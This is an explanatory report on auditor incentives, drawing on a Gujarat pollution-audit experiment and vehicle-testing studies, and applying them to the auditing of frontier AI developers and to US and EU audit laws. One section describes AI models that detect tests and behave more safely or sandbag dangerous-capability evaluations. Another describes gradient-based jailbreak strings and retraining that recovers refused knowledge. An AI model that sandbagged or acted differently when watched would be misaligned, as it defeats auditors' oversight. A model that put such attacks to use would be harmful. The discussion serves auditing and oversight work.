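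In the first year, auditors faced no stated consequence for a poor result in the back-checks. In the second, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants without telling the auditors. These visits let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems. They kept the results from the Board and did not use them to set anyone's pay.

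### What the reform changed

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were breaking the limit on fine particles from their boilers, but the back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent.

The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' back-checks fell in that range. Auditors probably chose readings that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

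Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings at control plants as within the limit. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points, but did not end it. At plants under the reform, auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's readings under each. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reform than at its other plants. This helps rule out that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

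About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 lower. The difference in air pollution was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit after cutting their pollution. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the Board had been lenient with every plant, better audits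 would probably have done little to reduce pollution in Gujarat's rivers.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers believed the high readings were genuine, since these plants had a history of violations, but the true effect could be little more than half the main estimate.

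### One package, four changes

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Their 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also expected some changes to fail without the others. For example, random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

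Reported pollution in the reform group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made them more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

After an audit firm had experienced a surprise back-check at a control plant, its reports on control plants became more accurate, presumably because it realised that somebody might now be checking those plants too. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

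Higher fees alone probably did not produce the change. An audit under the reform paid about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. An auditor who only wanted money would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

These clues suggest that detection mattered, but they don't show whether back-checks would have worked while plants still chose their own auditors. This gap matters to a regulator that has a small budget or faces hostile firms, because it may be able to introduce only part of the package.

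### Garages that compete to pass cars

A study of vehicle testing in New York State gives some idea of what can happen when customers choose who tests them. The state requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

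The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less. Most garages also repaired cars, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year to them. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return for the next year's test. In the model, B includes the repair work a garage would lose by failing a car.

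Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, make and model and for the area. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, a garage passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Nobody assigned garages to neighbourhoods at random, so the link might have another cause. Drivers in busy areas might look after their cars better, or mechanics might learn tricks from nearby garages. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours.

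A difference in the testing rules provided a better check. A mechanic can help a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes from its computer. This also resets several indicators, which show that the car is ready for a test only after someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to be tested with two indicators unset, but newer cars with only one, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

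These comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than in the Gujarat study because nobody retested the cars. The older cars also failed more often, which left more room for their pass rate to rise. The study is good evidence that competition for customers encourages leniency, but it cannot show how much cheating would disappear if the state assigned drivers to garages.

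New garages reacted to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers and could not offer a cheap first test. A regulator that hopes to improve auditing by licensing more auditors therefore risks bringing in newcomers who try to win clients by being lenient.

In 2010 New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, some undercover, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues' results suggest that this supervision was not enough to stop garages from competing on leniency.

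### Who finds violations in supplier factories

Large brands also hire auditors, usually to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied how who is on an audit team and who pays it affect what it reports. In a later summary, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) describe the results of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide.

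Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when their team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

The result on payment fits the model's prediction, since a supplier has more reason than a buyer to want a clean report. But suppliers that pay for their own audits might also run better factories. The Gujarat researchers could separate these explanations because they had chosen the plants at random and had independent readings. The supply-chain study had neither, so fewer recorded violations could mean that the auditors were lenient or there was less to find.

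The finding on repeat visits is open to the same doubt. An auditor who returns to a factory may have grown friendly with its managers, but the managers may also have fixed the problems the auditor found last time.

The simpler explanation for the training result is that trained auditors notice more. Buyers might instead send their best auditors to the suppliers that worry them most, but there is no other obvious reason why less experienced auditors would be sent to better factories. The result on all-male teams is harder to interpret, but women in a factory may tell a female auditor about harassment that they would not describe to a man.

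The simple model leaves out skill and trust, and assumes that the auditor has already seen the violation. An honest auditor who doesn't know what to look for will also write a clean report, and assigning auditors at random won't fix that.

### What better incentives cost

The Gujarat experiment is the strongest of these studies, and it supports a combined reform in which the regulator chooses the auditor, pays a realistic fee from a common fund, repeats some of the work and rewards accuracy. The other two studies support parts of this reform, particularly stopping firms from choosing and paying their own auditors. Each part also has drawbacks.

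Assigning auditors weakens their incentive to compete on quality. When companies choose their auditors, a quick or unusually skilled one can win more clients or charge more. Under random assignment at a fixed fee, an excellent auditor gets the same work and pay as a mediocre one, and both may do only enough to pass a back-check. The old market in Gujarat rewarded leniency, but Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could also charge higher prices there.

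Paying auditors for accuracy restores some of the incentive, and a regulator could also give more assignments to auditors who perform well. But the regulator can reward only what the back-checks measure. Gujarat's auditors also advised plants on controlling pollution, and a second reading of the waste water doesn't show whether that advice was good.

Frequent reassignment also wastes what auditors have learned about a company. A new auditor may need only a day to understand a small textile plant, but much longer for a bank's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields could stay with a company for more than a year. But a longer stay also gives them time to become friends with its managers.

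Some reformers would require companies to change auditors periodically but still let companies hire them. Three former chairmen of America's financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation after the Enron scandal, but it was not adopted. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on how long a company could keep the same auditor did not prevent widespread false reporting, which suggests that rotation does little if the company can choose another lenient auditor.

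Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do each other's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer firms are qualified to audit frontier AI developers, and the rules for paying those auditors raise similar problems.

Central payment requires somebody to provide the money and set the fee. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat scheme, but a permanent one would need a levy on plants or a public budget. If the fee is too low, auditors will skip measurements again. If it is too high, firms or taxpayers will pay extra for no benefit, and the auditors will lobby to keep the fee high.

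A cheaper compromise is to have the firm pay the auditor but not choose it, as when Britain's FCA appoints a skilled person itself. In the model, this should remove much of B, because the firm can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. It may work nearly as well as central payment, but we can't tell from the Gujarat experiment, which changed both who paid the auditor and who chose it.

Back-checks depend on a second group of inspectors whom the auditors cannot influence. Duflo and colleagues warn that the two groups might begin to collude if a scheme ran for longer than two years. The checks also work best when what they measure changes little over a week or two. A fire exit that was locked during an audit may be open when the second inspector arrives, and the auditor who correctly reported it as locked would then look inaccurate.

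The reform in Gujarat seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They stress that these figures are tentative. Their estimate of the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat, and they counted what plants spent on buying pollution-control equipment but not on running it.

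A regulator unsure whether it needs such a reform can start with a small number of secret back-checks, like those at the control plants, to learn how often its auditors report falsely before it pays to change the whole system. It would still need some inspectors of its own, or trusted outsiders like the engineering colleges, to carry out the checks.

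## Auditing the developers of advanced AI

The auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure and what the legal limits were. An auditor of a frontier AI developer would first have to decide what to examine, because the company runs many models and there is no generally accepted standard for how safe they must be.

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such audits. Under their plan, an auditor would judge a developer against its own policies and public claims, the law, and good industry practice.

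Many of the plan's 48 authors work for organisations that would supply or promote these audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, where the lead author, Miles Brundage, works. These organisations would gain work and influence if audits became compulsory. The authors openly acknowledge that today's outside assessments are weak, so their interest probably matters most in their argument that private auditors, rather than governments, should do most of the auditing.

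### More than a test of the model

The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broader changes, such as AI's effect on the economy, because an auditor could hardly trace them to one company's decisions.

A test of one model can be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's main chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company may also have an internal version with fewer restrictions or a special version for one large customer, and engineers may change the chatbot's filters a week after the audit. A model that behaves well in conversation may also cause harm once someone connects it to other software and lets it work alone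 for hours.

Security is easy to misjudge in the same way. A developer can protect its public product well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

The auditor would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Checking the hardware includes compute accounting, which means comparing the training runs the company has declared with records of what its chips did. A large gap would be worth knowing about, since it might mean that the company has a model it hasn't shown the auditor or that it keeps poor records.

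An auditor examining governance would want to know who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has. The auditor can check minutes and decision logs, and interview staff to learn whether they felt pressure to approve a model before its launch date. The answers also help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's other documents. Some of these decisions come long before a launch, because developers use models internally before selling them and may never sell the riskiest ones. An audit that begins when a product is nearly ready would miss much of this.

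### What auditors need to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four main kinds. The table also includes staff interviews, which Brundage and colleagues treat as another source of evidence.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Sends requests and reads the answers | Finding failures that users might meet |
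| **Grey-box** | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Finding weaknesses faster |
| **White-box** | The full model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks; finding hidden abilities |
| **Outside-the-box** | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing problems to their causes |
| **Interviews** | Conversations with staff and managers | Comparing written policy with practice |

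Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding a harmful answer. But a model can receive a practically unlimited number of different requests, so finding no harmful answers is little evidence that the model won't produce them.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the model's answer, and use those calculations to find a request that defeats its safeguards. This request is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by working on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

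The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check for hidden capabilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and retraining on a few harmful examples can make it accessible again. This lets the auditor see what a thief could do with stolen weights, which querying the finished product would not reveal.

Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could ask it many questions and find no flattery, but the evidence would be stronger if the auditor could not tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have little to base its flattery on. These methods are still imperfect, so they can only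 supplement ordinary tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It lets the auditor see how the system behaves and use the same method on very different models, and it creates less risk of a leak than deeper access would. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since queries may be enough to check how often a chatbot gives wrong opening hours but not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

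When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of leading closed models could do little more than query them and read some general documentation. Two years later, a few had also seen a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some had tested "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse. METR later got much more access to documents and staff at Anthropic, though this access excluded the models' architecture. Access to staff and documents has therefore improved faster than access to the models' inner workings.

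The labels can also mislead, so an audit report should list exactly what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count access to a model's chain of thought as grey-box, but elsewhere in the same paper they include it in their most basic audit, which they describe as black-box.

### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. It does not measure safety, so an auditor working at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

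| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months at least | Some model internals; logs, safety documents, decision records and interviews | That its samples are typical and the company is not deceiving it | $1 million or more |
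| **AAL-3: high** | Several years | All models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

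An AAL-1 audit can catch obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models one of the first audits at this level. They accept that such work would not meet the standards for an audit in some other fields.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can catch negligence, or a company that published only its best test results, but a company that set out to deceive them could probably succeed. AAL-3 should detect most concealment, including large secret training runs. AAL-4 is for situations where even a suspicious rival must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

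The plan recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Its summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but a later passage calls AAL-3 "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. In January 2026, the plan estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon. These dates look optimistic because several of the techniques needed had worked only on small systems.

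The plan's cost estimates are also very uncertain, by its own account. Britain's section 166 reviews cost several times the AAL-1 figure on average, so an audit of a frontier developer could well cost more than estimated.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that a filter on its chatbot blocks requests for help making biological weapons. The wording of the findings below is invented, but the evidence behind them follows the four levels.

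At AAL-1, the auditor could switch the filter off to check that the model would otherwise help with harmful requests. If it wouldn't, a blocked request would show little about what the filter adds. The auditor could then switch the filter on and try 1,000 harmful requests. If none got through, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3 per cent for requests chosen in the same way, but attackers look for unusual ones. A fair finding would be: "In three weeks, we found no reliable way past the filter in the version we tested." The auditor would have to take the company's word that customers use the same version.

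At AAL-2, the auditor could check that the two versions match and repeat some of the company's own tests. Release records and past incidents would show what managers knew when they approved the product. The auditor might conclude that the filter in the public product works as the company reports, and that managers followed their own rules when they released it. That conclusion would not cover a version the company had built for a customer outside the auditor's sample.

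An AAL-3 auditor could look at every version and monitor changes. It could report: "Every version available to customers has the filter, only named employees can use a version without it, and we expect to notice if that changes." This conclusion would be unreliable if someone at the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment. At AAL-4, the auditor could add: "We are confident that the company is not secretly running an unfiltered copy, even if it has tried to hide one."

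The auditor could not promise at any level that nobody will ever get past the filter. The higher levels mostly remove doubts about whether the company has been honest and complete, and even a completely honest company can have a filter with an undiscovered weakness.

Any of these findings could also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. If the developer replaced its filter, the finding about the old one would no longer count. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, and developers update their systems so often that a strict rule could leave them permanently uncertified.

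### Outside testing in early 2026

Most outside testing was far from AAL-2, according to Brundage and colleagues' account of practice up to January 2026. A few specialist organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, did most of it, along with government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field employed only a few hundred people full-time.

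These evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and often had only days. Most used the same kind of interface as ordinary customers, and strict request limits slowed them down. Some developers changed a model during a test, which made the earlier results useless.

Developers also had considerable control over what the public learned. They negotiated a confidential contract with each evaluator, covering access and the right to publish. They usually reported the results in system cards, which describe a new system's abilities and risks, but often left out the evaluators' methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside testers without naming them. OpenAI was more open and published extracts from its testing agreements.

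Some of the work was valuable despite these limits. The British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR read the unredacted version of a document behind Anthropic's report on sabotage, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI showed outside reviewers early drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, and asked for criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models, which they had the skills to do well, although as competitors they were not disinterested.

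These projects concentrated on models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Meta, Mistral and xAI had used outside assessors less consistently than Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators improved outside oversight at Anthropic and OpenAI later in 2026, but a voluntary system still leaves out the developers least willing to take part.

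### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. A thief could steal the weights from an auditor who has a copy, and an auditor who works for several developers might pass ideas between them, even by accident.

Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This is probably true of know-how, but auditors still add to the number of people who could leak something.

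A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers. Auditors could submit analyses through a special interface and get back only the results. They could also develop their tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because some kinds of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The developer would have to be able to refuse requests for such data, and someone independent would have to decide whether a refusal was justified.

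Auditors could do more sensitive work in a secure room at the company, on the company's own computers. Companies planning a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. A developer could also split its secrets among several auditors. That would limit the damage from a leak, but each auditor would see less of the company, which makes abstraction errors more likely. The lead auditor would therefore need to see at least all the others' conclusions.

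Cryptography might eventually make some of this unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else. The company might prove, for instance, that the model customers use is the one the auditor examined. The method is still too slow for the largest models, and it can prove only statements that someone has specified in advance. Auditors also need to be able to follow up things they didn't anticipate, such as an odd entry in a log.

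Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean very little. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often refused to promise not to do this. They want secure test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the company and the company's model weights from the auditor. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

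A company could also claim secrecy to hide bad news. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when they cannot get the evidence they need. The developer would then have to weigh keeping its secret against getting a worse report.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model might also behave differently when its instructions or surroundings suggest it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model could pick up this behaviour in training without its developer intending it or knowing about it.

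A model might act more safely during a test than it does with customers. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and so avoid the stricter safeguards that a high score would trigger. In either case, the auditor could reach the wrong conclusion even if both the auditor and the developer are honest.

This would defeat some remedies that work for ordinary audits, including back-checks. If a second evaluator gave the model a similar test, the model would probably recognise that one too, and the two results would agree.

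Auditors can make their tests look more like everyday use and compare the results with records of how the model behaves with real customers. They can also read the model's chain of thought, examine its internal activity, or retrain it to see whether its scores suddenly improve. Most of these checks need more than black-box access, which is a strong argument for giving auditors deeper access before they suspect a problem. But each check can fail, so an auditor who finds no sign of sandbagging should report which methods it used rather than simply declare the model honest.

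In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Later auditors can't rely on that estimate, so they need to explain why they believe their test results.

### Paying auditors when there are few clients

Evaluators of AI developers have mostly relied on charitable funding and payments from the developers themselves. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. They call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

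Dependence is difficult to avoid in such a small market. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. If an auditor's only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees, it would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. It could reduce that share by also auditing smaller AI companies, but selling other services to the six developers would increase its dependence on them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so an honest audit put both payments at risk.

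A pooled fund would be fairly simple to run, because the independent body that paid the auditors would collect a levy from only a few developers. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year at each of six companies, the fund would need $30 million a year. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024 as $25 billion, so the fund would need about 0.12 per cent of that.

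Asking business customers to pay for audits would spread the cost more widely, but each customer would be tempted to let the others pay. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive applies only to the risks they cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

A pooled fund would not be enough by itself, because even an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, depends on developers for access. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses much of what it evaluates, which may worry it more than losing a fee. Auditors therefore need a right of access that does not depend on pleasing the company, and probably only a law can provide one.

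Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be much harder than pooling their fees. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them would have to recuse themselves because their staff own shares in the company or recently worked there. AAL-3 also requires the same lead auditor for several years, which rules out frequent reassignment.

A regulator could instead choose the lead auditor for a fixed term. This takes the choice away from the developer, which is the main benefit of random assignment, and lets the regulator match the auditor's skills to the company's risks. The lead auditor could subcontract work to specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could take on narrow technical tasks this way, with no control over the audit's conclusions.

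Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine fields, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the dangers were serious and uncertain and a few companies dominated the market. The researchers conclude that governments should take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals and concern critical risks, such as those to national security. Private auditors could handle governance, most security work and simpler tests, under public supervision.

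Their study describes how these fields arrange audits but does not measure which arrangements work best. Their proposal also risks abstraction errors if the government tests the model while a private firm reviews the managers who decide how to use it, so the two would have to share their findings. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit enough experts. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that at least some can, although Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds.

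Auditors will still be in short supply, whoever pays for them. Stein and colleagues think that gathering the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. At a dozen per threat, auditing six developers for four threats each would take 288 people, which could be most of the field. If a regulator demanded thorough audits of every developer immediately, the audits would probably be rushed. It would do better to start with the developers of the most capable models, and to spend part of the levy on training new auditors and on having a second team repeat a sample of the first team's work.

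## Laws and agreements that provide for AI auditors

A frontier developer can decide which auditors to admit, and on what terms, unless a law prevents it. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice also provide for outside assessors, and six American companies promised at the White House to use them. The longest-running example is a narrower New York City law that has required employers since 2023 to audit some of the software they use to choose staff.

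| | Compulsory? | Who qualifies | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor examines | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City, Local Law 144** | Yes, if the tool is in scope | Anyone independent of the tool and the employer | Employer or vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | The public sees a summary | Nothing under this law |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Anyone competent with no financial interest in the developer | Developer | Compliance with the Act | State and public, after redactions | Possible fine if the developer broke the rules |
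| **California, SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | Registered auditors; a higher tier the state designates | The company | Controls needed to obey state law; the higher tier can also assess risks | The company | Nothing automatic |
| **EU notified bodies** | For some high-risk systems | Bodies that a national authority designates | Usually the provider | Technical documents and quality management | Provider; authorities on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
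| **EU code of practice** | For signatories, with exceptions | Qualified, independent evaluators | Developer | A model's systemic risks | The AI Office | The AI Office can investigate |
| **White House accord** | No | No legal test | No legal rule | Company safeguards | No legal duty to share it | No legal penalty |

Under almost all the laws and agreements in the table, the company can choose its auditor and pays for the audit. In Gujarat this arrangement led to widespread false reporting, so the other provisions of each law or agreement have to make up for this weakness.

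### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. The software must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, and an employer that uses it must publish a summary of the results and warn candidates in advance. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the software.

The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate could cite the figures in a lawsuit.

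An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to publish nothing, and the city's rules make this easy. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers also read the applications can decide that the rules don't cover its tool, and outsiders can't easily check how much weight the managers gave its output.

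For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, as a job-seeker might. The students found audit reports from only 18 and notices from 13.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided its tool was out of scope, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it means nobody can calculate a compliance rate from public information. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had more reason not to publish them.

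The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Those who tried to complain might not have reached the department, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls.

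The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Better enforcement would have helped, but even a diligent inspector would have had to find out how each employer used its software before knowing whether the law applied.

Local Law 144 created some work for auditors, and its independence rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it did little to change auditors' incentives. The employer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the city does not routinely repeat any of the auditor's calculations.

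### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois gave companies much less discretion to decide whether its law applies to them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company might dispute how to count the operations, but it can't avoid the audit by claiming that a manager made the final decision.

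From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to check whether it follows the Illinois Act's safety rules. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people, and follow it. Neither California's nor New York State's law on frontier developers requires such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

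The auditor must have demonstrated competence and have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. But the state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI.

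Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so a developer might argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor limited to documents would struggle to detect most of the abstraction errors that worry Brundage and colleagues.

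The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy too. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but the Act gives officials no clear right to read the redacted passages. Britain's FCA is in a stronger position because it receives a skilled person's full report.

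A bad audit report carries no penalty of its own, but it can lead to one, because the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty for that, or for skipping an audit, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a cynical developer could save money by refusing its first audit, though the bad publicity would probably cost it more than it saved.

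SB 315 is the only American law covered here that will require frontier developers to hire auditors, and outsiders will be able to check the published reports for poor work. It does less to keep auditors honest. In the simple model of a lying auditor, B is the future business that a favorable report protects. Illinois bans payment by result, but a developer can still reward a favorable report with next year's contract. L, the auditor's loss if it is caught lying, is mostly damage to its reputation, because the Act sets no penalty for a false audit.

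The developer also writes the framework that the auditor uses to judge it. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but lets the developer set its own thresholds for danger. An auditor could therefore accurately report that a company had fully complied with its framework, even if the commitments in it were weak.

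### California registers its auditors

California's legislators have tried several times to require AI audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, would have required an annual audit, and bills on health care and chatbots originally included similar requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis from July, found that none of these requirements had become law. Two bills still before the legislature would have required yearly audits of companion chatbots.

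Business groups objected that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, common standards and someone to discipline them. The objection is reasonable, but waiting for all this could delay audits indefinitely, because few people will train as AI auditors until companies have to hire them.

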